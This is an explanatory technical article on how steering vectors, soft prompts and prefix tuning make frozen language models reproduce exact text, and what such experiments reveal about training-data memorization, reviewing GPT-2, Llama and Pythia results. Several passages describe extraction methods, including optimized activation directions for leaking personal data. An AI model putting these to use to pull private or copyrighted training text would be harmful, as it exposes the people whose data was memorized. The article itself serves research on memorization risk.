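# Steering vectors and soft prompts that make language models reproduce training text, and what they show about memorization risk

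## Memorized text and the ways to put a learned vector into a model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, which sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Most of that text leaves only a statistical trace in the weights, but models can reproduce some passages word for word, including phone numbers and stretches of copyrighted books. Researchers call this memorization and study it mainly for its implications for privacy and copyright.

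The usual way to look for memorized text is to type a prompt and read the output. Since about 2020, researchers have also been able to freeze the model, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged, and insert a learned vector, a list of numbers that is inserted into the model's input or changes its internal state while it runs. With a suitable vector, a frozen model will output a chosen string exactly. The model may have memorized the string during training, or the vector may have supplied it, since the vector has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers of its own. The main difficulty in interpreting the experiments is telling these explanations apart, which requires some knowledge of what happens between a model's input and its output.

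### From a sentence to the next token

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an interactive guide built around the small model GPT-2, uses the example text "Data visualization empowers". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The four tokens here are "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), and each has its own embedding, a vector that represents the token. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding has 768 entries. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position, then passes the four sums through twelve layers.

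Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. This lets the vector for "powers" include the information that "em" came just before it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so each position has a single running vector that every layer updates. The value of that vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, a change to one hidden state can affect the layers above it and the positions after it, but nothing earlier.

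After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are often adjusted first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. In an example from Cho and colleagues' tool, "visualize" has a 73 percent probability among five candidates at a low temperature and 22 percent at a high one. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

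The probability of a whole continuation $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a text $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of $y$ before position $t$. This product shrinks fast. If every token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 90 percent, sampling will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$), while greedy decoding will produce it every time.

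### Memorization and the prefix-suffix test

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes a training sequence as memorized if the model gives it an unusually high probability compared with similar text it was not trained on. A sequence that was in the training data is called a member, and any other sequence is a non-member. Near-duplicates of training sequences also count as members, because the model has in effect been trained on their content. Extraction means getting a memorized sequence to appear in the model's output. It is narrower than memorization because a model can encode a passage that no known prompt reliably brings out.

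The definition behind most measurements comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when it receives $p$ and decodes greedily. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The opening $p$ is the prefix and the continuation $s$ is the suffix. (Later authors often call this "discoverable" memorization and reserve "extractable" for text that someone without the training data can get out, so the same word can mean different things in different papers.)

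A suffix as short as a phone number is hard to test because a model may produce it without having memorized it. The most common choice is a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024). The tester feeds in the prefix, lets the model generate 50 tokens, and compares them with the true suffix. The exact extraction rate is the share of passages for which all 50 tokens match.

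Carlini and colleagues applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection of 825 gigabytes. Their main set of passages deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the Pile, so its percentages are useful for comparisons but do not estimate how much of the whole collection the models memorized. The largest model, with six billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages exactly when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65 percent when given 450. GPT-2, which had a different training set, completed about 6 percent, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what GPT-2 got right was number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, which any competent model can continue. Some of any extraction rate therefore comes from predictable text rather than memorization, and more recent work has turned this kind of comparison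 into a calibrated test.

The greedy version of the test also misses some memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and diverged from the true suffix, even though the true suffix as a whole was more probable than the text that greedy decoding produced. Computing the probability of the entire suffix, and counting the suffix as extractable if that probability is above some threshold, avoids this problem. One threshold in use is 0.001, or about one success in a thousand draws. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this threshold as very conservative. Exact matching under greedy decoding is still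 the most common measure, including in developers' own reports on new models.

How much memorized text a model reproduces also depends heavily on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but reached 799 digits when given "pi is 3.14159". The two added words led the model to produce more of the digits it had already memorized. This raises the question of what an input found by systematic optimization could extract, especially one that need not consist of words.

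### Where the vector enters

A typed prompt can only use the embeddings the model already has, one per token in the vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction by placing a few free vectors, each the size of an embedding, in front of the input's embeddings. They trained those vectors while keeping the model frozen. The trained vectors form a soft prompt, and training them is called prompt tuning. The method was meant to adapt one large model to many tasks efficiently, not to study memorization. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. These vectors need not match the embedding of any token, so a user who can only type text cannot enter them.

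Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* a few months earlier, goes deeper into the model. (Its "prefix" is a set of trained vectors and has no connection with the prefix of a training passage.) It too adds virtual positions in front of the text, but it sets their contents at every layer. Since later tokens can reach those positions only through attention, the method comes down to a supply of learned keys and values. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) writes this out. With $T$ virtual positions, numbered $-T$ to $-1$, the attention output at a real position $i$ becomes

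$$z_i = \sum_{j=-T}^{i} \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, and $d$ is their size. For negative $j$ the keys and values come from training; for the rest, the frozen model computes them as usual. The virtual positions need no queries, because the model never computes hidden states for them. Li and Liang argue that free embeddings can express strictly more than real words can, and that control of every layer can express more again. The influence of a soft prompt on the upper layers has to pass through all the frozen layers below, whereas prefix tuning acts on each layer directly.

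A steering vector adds no positions at all. It changes hidden states that the model computes anyway. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, write the operation as

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, d_\ell$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, $d_\ell$ is the steering vector for that layer, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. The experimenter chooses the layer or layers, and also the positions: every token, or perhaps only the first, in which case attention carries the effect forward.

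In the phone number example, if each word of "My phone number is" is one token, the input has four positions. A soft prompt of two vectors lengthens it to six. Prefix tuning leaves the four embeddings unchanged and gives every layer extra keys and values to attend to. A steering vector keeps the input at four positions and shifts the hidden states at a layer such as the sixth.

### How to find the vector

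Wherever the vector enters, researchers who train it for a text use essentially the same objective. Write $v$ for the adjustable numbers, $\theta$ for the frozen weights, $y$ for the target tokens and $x$ for whatever text comes before them, which may be nothing more than a marker for the start of a text. The best vector is

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; v)$$

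that is, the one that makes the summed log-probability of the target as high as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum without moving its maximum.

In practice, $v$ often starts out random. The researcher runs the model with $v$ in place and the true target tokens as input, and records the probability of each correct next token. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back through a network, then shows how to change each entry of $v$ to raise the sum. These updates change $v$ but not the model's weights. When there are many training texts, the sum runs over all of them. Researchers can also count only some of the tokens, such as the suffixes. After many updates, the researcher tests $v$ by having the model generate the text from $x$ and $v$ without the target, with each token it produces becoming the input for the next.

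Many steering vectors come from a simpler calculation with no target text in it. The researcher collects $N$ pairs of responses to the same prompts, one response showing some behaviour and the other not, and averages the difference between the hidden states they produce. The definition in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) amounts to subtracting one average from another:

$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{without}}$$

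where the first term is the average hidden state, or activation, at layer $\ell$ over the $N$ responses that show the behaviour, and the second is the average over the $N$ that do not. Adding this vector pushes the model toward the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The method works well for something like refusal, which is easy to provoke and easy to recognize. It suits leaked personal data less well, according to Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (PII is personally identifiable information, such as email addresses). Models seldom emit such data, and even when they do it is usually not the most likely output, so the activations mostly reflect other things. They therefore used optimization instead.

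How a vector is made affects whether it could be the source of a reproduced text. A vector averaged over many pairs is unlikely to carry any particular string, but optimization can write the details of one string into a vector if the objective rewards that string.

### Three experimental designs

How much a successful reproduction reveals about memorization therefore depends on the text used to train the vector. The simplest design uses a fitted vector, which is trained on the same string it is supposed to produce. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) fits one steering vector per sentence, and *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) trains input vectors separately for each text. Because every token of the target shapes the vector during training, the vector can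 supply text that the model never memorized. Kuratov and colleagues showed this with frozen models that also reproduced random word sequences and fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release.

A shared vector avoids the problem if it is tested on passages it wasn't trained on. In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 passages from the Pile, trained a soft prompt on 14,000 of them, and measured the exact extraction rate on the other 1,000, with and without the soft prompt. Unless the test suffixes overlap with the training passages, the soft prompt cannot contain them, so it can raise the extraction rate only through its effect on the frozen model. The increase could still come from ordinary prediction, because the soft prompt might make the model better at continuing text of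 this kind.

Both designs require the target text, or at least a good sample of the training data. The method used by Marchyok and colleagues requires neither. They had each model generate 200,000 texts, used software to mark whatever looked like a name, email address or phone number, and trained steering vectors to raise the probability of the marked tokens. Then they counted how many distinct items in the steered output occurred in the training data. This setup is close to the situation of someone who downloads an open model and knows nothing about its training set. It is less clean than splitting passages into training and test sets, because some of the generated texts may already contain real records, which can reappear in the final count.

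## One steering vector per sentence in GPT-2

Fitted vectors came out of research on text generation rather than privacy. In 2019 Nishant Subramani, Samuel Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho asked whether a frozen language model could serve as a general-purpose decoder, turning a suitable vector back into any sentence they chose. Their models were LSTMs, an older architecture that reads tokens one at a time and carries a hidden state from each one to the next. Subramani's retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes how the team trained the models on 50 million sentences from a news archive and froze them. They then added a single vector to the hidden state at every step and adjusted it to make a target sentence as probable as possible. The largest model, whose hidden state has 1,024 entries, reproduced at least 99 percent of the tokens correctly.

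This bears on memorization because the team knew exactly what its models had trained on. It drew 100 of the target sentences from a part of the archive that it had held back from training, and another 50 from a translation dataset. A few stock phrases may appear in both the training text and the held-back text, but the models cannot have memorized the held-back sentences as a group. The vectors also reproduced strings of up to 28 randomly drawn tokens almost perfectly.

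The optimization was slow, and at the time it did not run well on graphics processors. Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to GPT-2 and found that ordinary gradient descent was enough. They added their vector simultaneously at the embeddings, at every layer and just before the output. Subramani and colleagues (2022) investigated how little intervention was needed.

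### Fitting a vector to one sentence

The 2022 paper introduced the term "steering vector" for a vector that makes the model produce one exact sentence under greedy decoding. Subramani notes that researchers now mostly use the term for vectors that push a model toward a concept or an attitude. Early and later papers can therefore seem to disagree about what steering vectors do when they are describing different things.

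The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. For each sentence, the experimenters fitted one vector $z$ of 768 numbers, the size of the model's hidden states, using at most 500 gradient updates from a random start. To test $z$, they gave the model only that vector and a start-of-text marker. The model decoded greedily, where one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong, until it produced an end marker or reached 1,024 tokens.

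The experimenters tried adding $z$ at the embeddings, at the output head (the final step that turns a hidden state into token probabilities), or inside a layer, after either its attention step or its feed-forward network. They also varied whether they added it at every position or only at the first.

The researchers fitted vectors to 256 sentences, 64 each from film dialogue, classic books, news articles and Wikipedia. From each source, they took eight sentences in each of eight length bins, which ranged from 5–10 words to 40–128 words.

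They scored the results with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that gives credit for partial matches. BLEU takes the output's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four, and works out what share of each also occurs in the target. Calling those shares $p_1$ to $p_4$,

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that applies only if the output is shorter than the target. (A smoothed version, which the paper uses, keeps the score from collapsing to zero when no run of four matches.) Suppose the target is "here a curious difficulty presented itself" and the model ends with "themselves" instead. Counting words as tokens, the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and the score is 76. A single wrong word in a short sentence is therefore expensive, and an average close to 100 means that nearly all the sentences came back intact. It is still a softer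 measure than the exact extraction rate, which would count this example as a failure.

### Where in the model the vector works

| Where the vector is added | BLEU, every position | BLEU, first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Output head | 6.72 | – |

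Injecting the steering vector works almost perfectly across a wide middle region of the network but hardly works at the two ends. With the twelve layers numbered from 0 to 11, every injection point from layer 1 to layer 9 scored above 98.

The failure at the output head follows from simple algebra. The head multiplies the hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, so adding $z$ there gives

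$$W(h_t + z) = W h_t + W z$$

and the second term is the same at every position. The vector can make certain words likelier throughout the sentence but has no means of putting them in order. Subramani and colleagues give a looser version of this explanation, that the model has very little capacity above that point.

They guess that vectors added at the embeddings do poorly because this level captures low-level information. In the layer-by-layer scores, a vector added after the first layer's attention step scored 33.25, about the same as at the embeddings, while one added after that layer's feed-forward network scored 97.68. The obstacle therefore seems to be in the first feed-forward network.

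The first-position results are the most surprising in the table. The vector changes one hidden state, at the start marker in one layer, and the model then reproduces up to 128 words. Later positions can access the change only through attention in the layers above. How strongly each position attends to it depends on that position's query, which depends on the text so far, so a constant vector can lead to a different token at each step.

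The fitting is also reliable. The experimenters repeated it from eight random starting points for each of the 64 book sentences, and for 63 of them all eight vectors recovered the text perfectly. The mean of the eight vectors also worked, with a BLEU of 99.4. Evidently, a region of vectors around each solution yields the same sentence.

Shrinking the vector did make the reproduced sentences less accurate. The experimenters fitted fewer numbers and used a fixed, untrained random matrix to expand them to the model's 768 dimensions. With 576 numbers BLEU fell to 93.93, with 384 to 83.29 and with 192 to 43.43. Short sentences were still recovered at every size, and long ones failed first. This would be expected if the vector stores the sentence and runs out of room. At full size it has more than enough room. By the paper's count, 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-token sentence stored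 as plain text takes up 896.

Adding more adjustable numbers does not always improve the score, though. The experimenters also placed fitted vectors in front of the input, as in a soft prompt, so that all tokens could attend to them. One vector reached a BLEU of 81.7 on the book sentences and ten reached 98.7, but fifty reached only 98.5. Those fifty vectors contain 38,400 adjustable numbers and still did slightly worse than 768 numbers in the middle of the network. Since the score had stopped rising by ten vectors, the limit was probably the optimization or the route through the lower layers rather than a lack of capacity, at least in a model this small.

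### Shuffled and random text

To test whether a vector of this size might simply be storing the sentence, Subramani and colleagues made two altered versions of the set of 64 book sentences. In one, they shuffled the tokens within each sentence. In the other, they replaced each sentence with a sequence of the same length, drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. They then fitted vectors to all three sets at layer 6.

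Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for random tokens. The gap between random tokens and the other two sets was relatively larger when the vector was added only at the first position. The paper concludes that the vectors are "not simply memorizing".

That phrase means that the vector itself is not memorizing. The paper tested whether $z$ works like a compressed file that the model merely unpacks, or relies on what the model has learned about language. The control distinguishes these possibilities well. In an ordinary sentence, GPT-2 already gives high probability to many of the right tokens, such as "roll" after "rock 'n'", so the vector needs to intervene only where the model would have predicted a different token. Shuffling the words removes most of this help from the model but leaves a plausible set of words. With random tokens, the model provides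 almost no help, and the vector has to specify nearly every choice among some 50,000 vocabulary entries.

The control does not show whether GPT-2 had memorized the book sentences, because a newly written fluent sentence would have the same advantage over random tokens as one from the training data. Isolating memorization would have required comparing training sentences with equally ordinary sentences from outside the training set, and the experiment did not include that comparison. The results therefore support the paper's opening hypothesis, that the information needed to generate a target sentence "is already encoded within the model", only in the weak sense that the model encodes knowledge of English.

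With a steering vector, GPT-2 reproduced random strings nearly as well as real sentences. In the 2020 version of the experiment, Subramani and Suresh report that the error on random tokens was five times the error on real text. Real text scored about 98.4 at full size, so random text must have scored about 92. GPT-2 cannot have learned the random strings in training, so the vector supplied their text.

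### Whether GPT-2 had seen the sentences

Knowing which of the 256 sentences were in GPT-2's training data would help, but nobody outside OpenAI can look them up. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, the developers never released the data in a form people can browse. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the data, a collection called WebText. It contains about eight million documents, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. The developers removed every Wikipedia document because so many test sets draw on Wikipedia.

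A quarter of the test sentences therefore came from a source that OpenAI had deliberately taken out. The exclusion is not watertight, since other sites copy Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sentences came from a dataset called WikiText-103, and Radford and colleagues found that 2.42 percent of the eight-word sequences in its test portion also occur in WebText. Many such overlaps are common phrases, though some are real duplicates. (The steering experiments used the validation portion of the same dataset, for which there is no published figure.)

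There is weak evidence that WebText did include text from the other domains. The same overlap analysis found Kipling's *The Jungle Book* in WebText, along with about 15 percent of the news documents in a question-answering benchmark. Subramani's team used neither of these sources, but the findings show that WebText contains out-of-copyright classics and news stories. One of the sentences recovered in 2020, "Mine is a long and a sad tale!", comes from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which could plausibly be in WebText too.

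Wikipedia sentences are recovered about as well as sentences from the other domains, although they should do worse if recovery depended on memorization. With full-size vectors, Subramani and Suresh report a BLEU of 98.14 for Wikipedia, 98.01 for books, 98.42 for news and 98.91 for film dialogue. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a difference, but the gap is also small with smaller vectors. With 384 numbers, Wikipedia scored 84.76 and books 85.40. With 192, where most sentences fail, they scored 34.36 and 34.86. The comparison is crude, because the domains differ in style and nobody knows which book sentences GPT-2 had seen. Still, if membership in the training data had an effect large enough to explain near-perfect recovery, it should be visible here.

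There is also little reason to expect such an effect in this model. Radford and colleagues found that all their GPT-2 models predicted WebText documents from the training set about as well as documents held out of it. Some passages were surely exceptions, but GPT-2 would have predicted a randomly chosen training sentence about as well as a similar sentence it had not been trained on.

### Why an averaged vector does not carry a string

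A recent experiment shows how much of this success depends on optimization. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tried to store what a user says in one conversation as a vector and add it back in a later conversation where the statement no longer appears, using two open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. To store "My dog's name is Pepper", Jumle ran a few ordinary follow-up messages through the model twice, once after the statement and once without it. The stored vector is the average difference between the two sets of hidden states at three late layers, so it involves no training. A filter adds the vector only when the topic of the new conversation matches, and it left about 98 percent of unrelated replies unchanged.

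When a request needed a stored fact, the models used it correctly in at most 15 percent of replies, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the statement was in the prompt. Doubling the vectors' normal strength made the results worse. More than 85 percent of replies then mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating words in a loop. When asked for the dog's name, for example, the model answered "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vectors also did not help with yes/no questions about the facts. Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, carried over somewhat better, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

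Jumle's explanation is that attention recomputes what a statement in the prompt implies for each new question, whereas a stored vector is a fixed average of the statement's effects across questions. Averaging cancels out whatever varies between questions, so all that remains of a fact is a constant push toward one word. The looping fits this explanation. It also resembles the failure at GPT-2's output head, where a constant bonus for certain words could not put them in the right places either.

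The vectors of Subramani and colleagues are fixed too, so being fixed cannot be the whole explanation. Their every-position version adds the same 768 numbers at each step, much as Jumle does, yet GPT-2 reproduces the sentence perfectly. The two methods choose the numbers differently. Averaging measures how hidden states differ between two conditions, without testing what the model outputs when the result is added back. Optimization involves testing that output token by token, hundreds of times, and adjusting the vector to reduce the errors. If a candidate vector gives the right first six tokens and the wrong seventh, the gradient indicates how to change all 768 entries to correct the seventh while keeping the other six. The resulting vector need not resemble any state the model enters by itself, as long as it produces the right response in the layers above it.

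The averaged vector also had the harder task. A fitted vector has to produce one string from one fixed starting point, while Jumle's averaged vector had to supply a fact in whatever form a new question required. The models and layers were different too, so the two results are not a controlled comparison of the methods.

The mean of eight vectors fitted to the same sentence still produced that sentence, since all eight encoded it. Subramani and colleagues also averaged the vectors fitted to 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, which gave them a direction for sentiment. Adding it to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the output to "the desserts were very tasty". Although each of the 200 vectors had been fitted to the wording of one review, the difference between the averages contributed the tone that the reviews on each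 side had in common.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares learned and averaged vectors on a single task, in which a model has to treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real city, in this case London. The averaged vector is the model's average activation on "London" minus its activation on the codename, and adding it works well in early layers. The learned vectors point in very different directions from the averaged one, and often from each other when training starts from different random seeds. Averaging can work here because the model already has a representation of London to copy. The model presumably has no existing state that would make it recite an arbitrary sentence, so the optimizer has to construct one.

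## How much text a single input vector can carry

Subramani's team recovered sentences of at most 128 words from GPT-2, and the vectors worked best in the middle of the network. Kuratov and colleagues tested how long a text one vector could carry at the input of newer and larger models. They placed a trainable vector, the size of a token embedding, in front of the text as a soft prompt of length one and fitted it with up to 5,000 updates. For larger models and longer texts, this took 10 to 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

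The team tested fourteen open models with 130 million to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of text. PG-19 is a collection of Project Gutenberg books in the Pile, so the Pythia family of models trained on it. The fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late to be in any of the models' training data. The random texts are sequences of words drawn from a list of 100,000. For four of the models, the table shows the longest text that reached 99 percent token accuracy and the average information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about a text.

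| Model | Books (PG-19) | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens, 396 bits | 80 tokens, 378 bits | 65 tokens, 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens, 793 bits | 192 tokens, 777 bits | 139 tokens, 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens, 2,120 bits | 512 tokens, 2,214 bits | 316 tokens, 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits | 1,568 tokens, 4,769 bits | 792 tokens, 4,541 bits |

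Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book from a single vector, and nearly 800 tokens of random words, which it cannot have memorized. Models, even the Pythia ones, reproduced books no better than fan fiction. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that memorization of the books does not explain the result. That seems right for average passages. But models memorize only a small part of their training text, so a sample of 50 book passages per length probably contained few memorized ones, and the researchers did not test those separately.

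The accuracy figures also overstate how well the model can reproduce text on its own, because Kuratov and colleagues measured them with teacher forcing. The model receives the true preceding tokens at every step, so a mistake cannot affect the next prediction. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,568 tokens. Accuracy was 99.96 percent with teacher forcing but averaged only 40 percent when the model generated the text by itself, and it varied enormously between texts. In related runs, almost all of the few errors that remained under teacher forcing were in the first two tokens, after which greedy decoding diverged from the original text.

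To fix this, they fitted the vector to the first token alone, then to the first two, and so on, starting each stage from the previous solution and stopping when they could no longer reproduce the text perfectly. The vector reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error, so the original figure is only slightly too high.

### What a text costs in bits

The bits in the table come from the model's own predictions. The cost of a text $y$ after a context $x$ is

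$$H(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token takes 1 bit to encode if the model gives it a probability of one half, 3 bits at one eighth, and no bits at a probability of one. The total for a text is roughly the length of the shortest file from which someone with the same model could rebuild it. Kuratov and colleagues built such files with Pythia-160M and a standard coding method, and shrank the book passages to about a seventh of their original size. Random words, which are harder to predict, shrank to only about a third.

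If $H_v(y)$ is the cost of the same text with the vector $v$ in place, the information gain is

$$C_H = H(y) - H_v(y)$$

For a given model, Kuratov and colleagues found that the maximum gain is nearly constant. If a text costs less than this maximum, the vector brings its cost down to almost zero and the model reproduces it. If the text costs more, the vector removes about the same number of bits and the rest remains. This explains why Llama-3.1-8B managed half as many tokens of random words as of prose. Each random token costs more, so fewer fit, but the total number of bits is similar. (The Pythia models do not fit the pattern as well, since they gained more bits on random words than on prose.)

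The maximum is far below the vector's raw storage capacity. An input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and the gain on books is about 7 percent of that. Some of the capacity is wasted because many different vectors produce the same text. Vectors fitted from different random starts often lie far apart, and points on the straight line between them produce errors, whereas the average of the GPT-2 vectors still worked. The vector also takes up more disk space than the text it reproduces, as Subramani and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The "x1500" compression in the paper's abstract refers to the number of embeddings, with one vector replacing about 1,500, not to bytes.

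Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of input vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens with one vector and 7,168 with 16. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves a related upper limit for a different task, in which a soft prompt has to make the model give the right output for each of many inputs. The number of input-output pairs that a transformer can reliably learn this way grows at most linearly with the length of the prompt.

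### A memorized string and a new one

Suppose a researcher fits a vector to each of two 50-token strings, and the model also receives the 50 tokens that come before each string. The model has memorized the first string and gives every token in it a probability of 90 percent. Each token then takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits to encode, and the whole string takes 7.6 bits. The second string is newly written prose. At 3 bits per token, which is about the rate for book text with Llama-3.1-8B in the exact reconstructions by Tarasov and colleagues, it takes 150 bits.

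A vector of 768 16-bit numbers contains 12,288 raw bits, more than 80 times the 150 bits needed for the new string. The usable capacity is much smaller but still sufficient. Pythia-160M, whose input vectors also have 768 numbers, gained almost 400 bits on prose. The researcher should therefore expect to recover both strings perfectly, even though the vector supplies 150 bits for the new string and almost none for the memorized one. Greedy decoding can reproduce the memorized string without a vector because the model already ranks every correct token first.

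The memorized string requires little additional information only when the model is given the prefix. Without it, the model has no indication of which passage is coming, and the opening tokens may require as much information as those of any other text until the model has enough context to continue from memory. Kuratov and colleagues gave no prefix, so their vectors had to supply this information too. This would have reduced any advantage that memorized book passages had over the fan fiction, particularly in the small models, whose limit was 80 to 200 tokens.

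### Memory tokens and generation in one pass

In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) used nearly the same method. They added a new entry to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, stopping when the model generated the target text exactly or after 3,000 updates. Their English texts came from a blog post they chose because it was too recent to be in the training data, and their Spanish texts came from a university website. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages, which averaged 23 tokens in the shortest set and 237 in the longest. GPT-2 reproduced 11 of the 20 short passages and none of the longer ones. Its failure on the longer passages is unsurprising, because even at 3 bits per token a 200-token passage requires 600 bits, more than Pythia-160M could get from a vector of the same size.

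Sastre and Rosá could not get the models to use these embeddings for anything except reciting the text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a fitted vector in front of the text it encoded, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning fell from 62 to 41 percent, even though the model could still read the text. A vector can evidently make a model produce a passage without giving it the passage in a form it can use.

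In all these experiments the model generates one token at a time, so each correct token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by making the frozen model predict the whole text in a single pass, with none of its tokens in the input. The input consists of one trained vector followed by many copies of another. Copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts, but with two vectors Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of books or new fan fiction and 512 tokens of random words.

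Again, whether the model had seen the text made no systematic difference, but the number of bits was no longer similar across kinds of text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest recoverable book passages required about 1,350 bits on average and the longest random texts about 2,190. One would expect this difference if the vectors have to specify much of what the model would normally predict from the preceding words. The formula for the number of bits assumes that those words are available, so it overstates how much the model can contribute in this setting.

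### What a prefix can and cannot change

It is tempting to argue that a frozen model can only output what it already contains, so a soft prompt that makes it recite a text must be bringing the text out of the weights. A theoretical result appears to support this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed what happens in an attention layer when a trained vector $s$ joins the input. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ originally gives to position $j$, and $\alpha_i$ the share that it now gives to the new vector. Shares must add up to one, so all the old ones shrink by the same factor:

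$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}$$

If a position attended twice as strongly to one word as to another, it still does. The output of the layer at that position changes from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\, W_V s$$

where $W_V s$ is the value that the layer computes from the new vector. The added term has the same direction at every position, and only its strength varies.

Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in small transformers. They trained one to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85 percent accuracy, but prefix tuning gave 0 percent. They trained another model on four tasks without indicating which one to perform, and a prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25 percent to at least 90. Prefix tuning failed completely at counting how often each number occurs in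 a list, while a small weight update with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92 percent. They conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills learned in training but cannot add a completely new one.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in a model that had learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. A soft prompt improved its predictions for a mixture of two coins but could not make them optimal.

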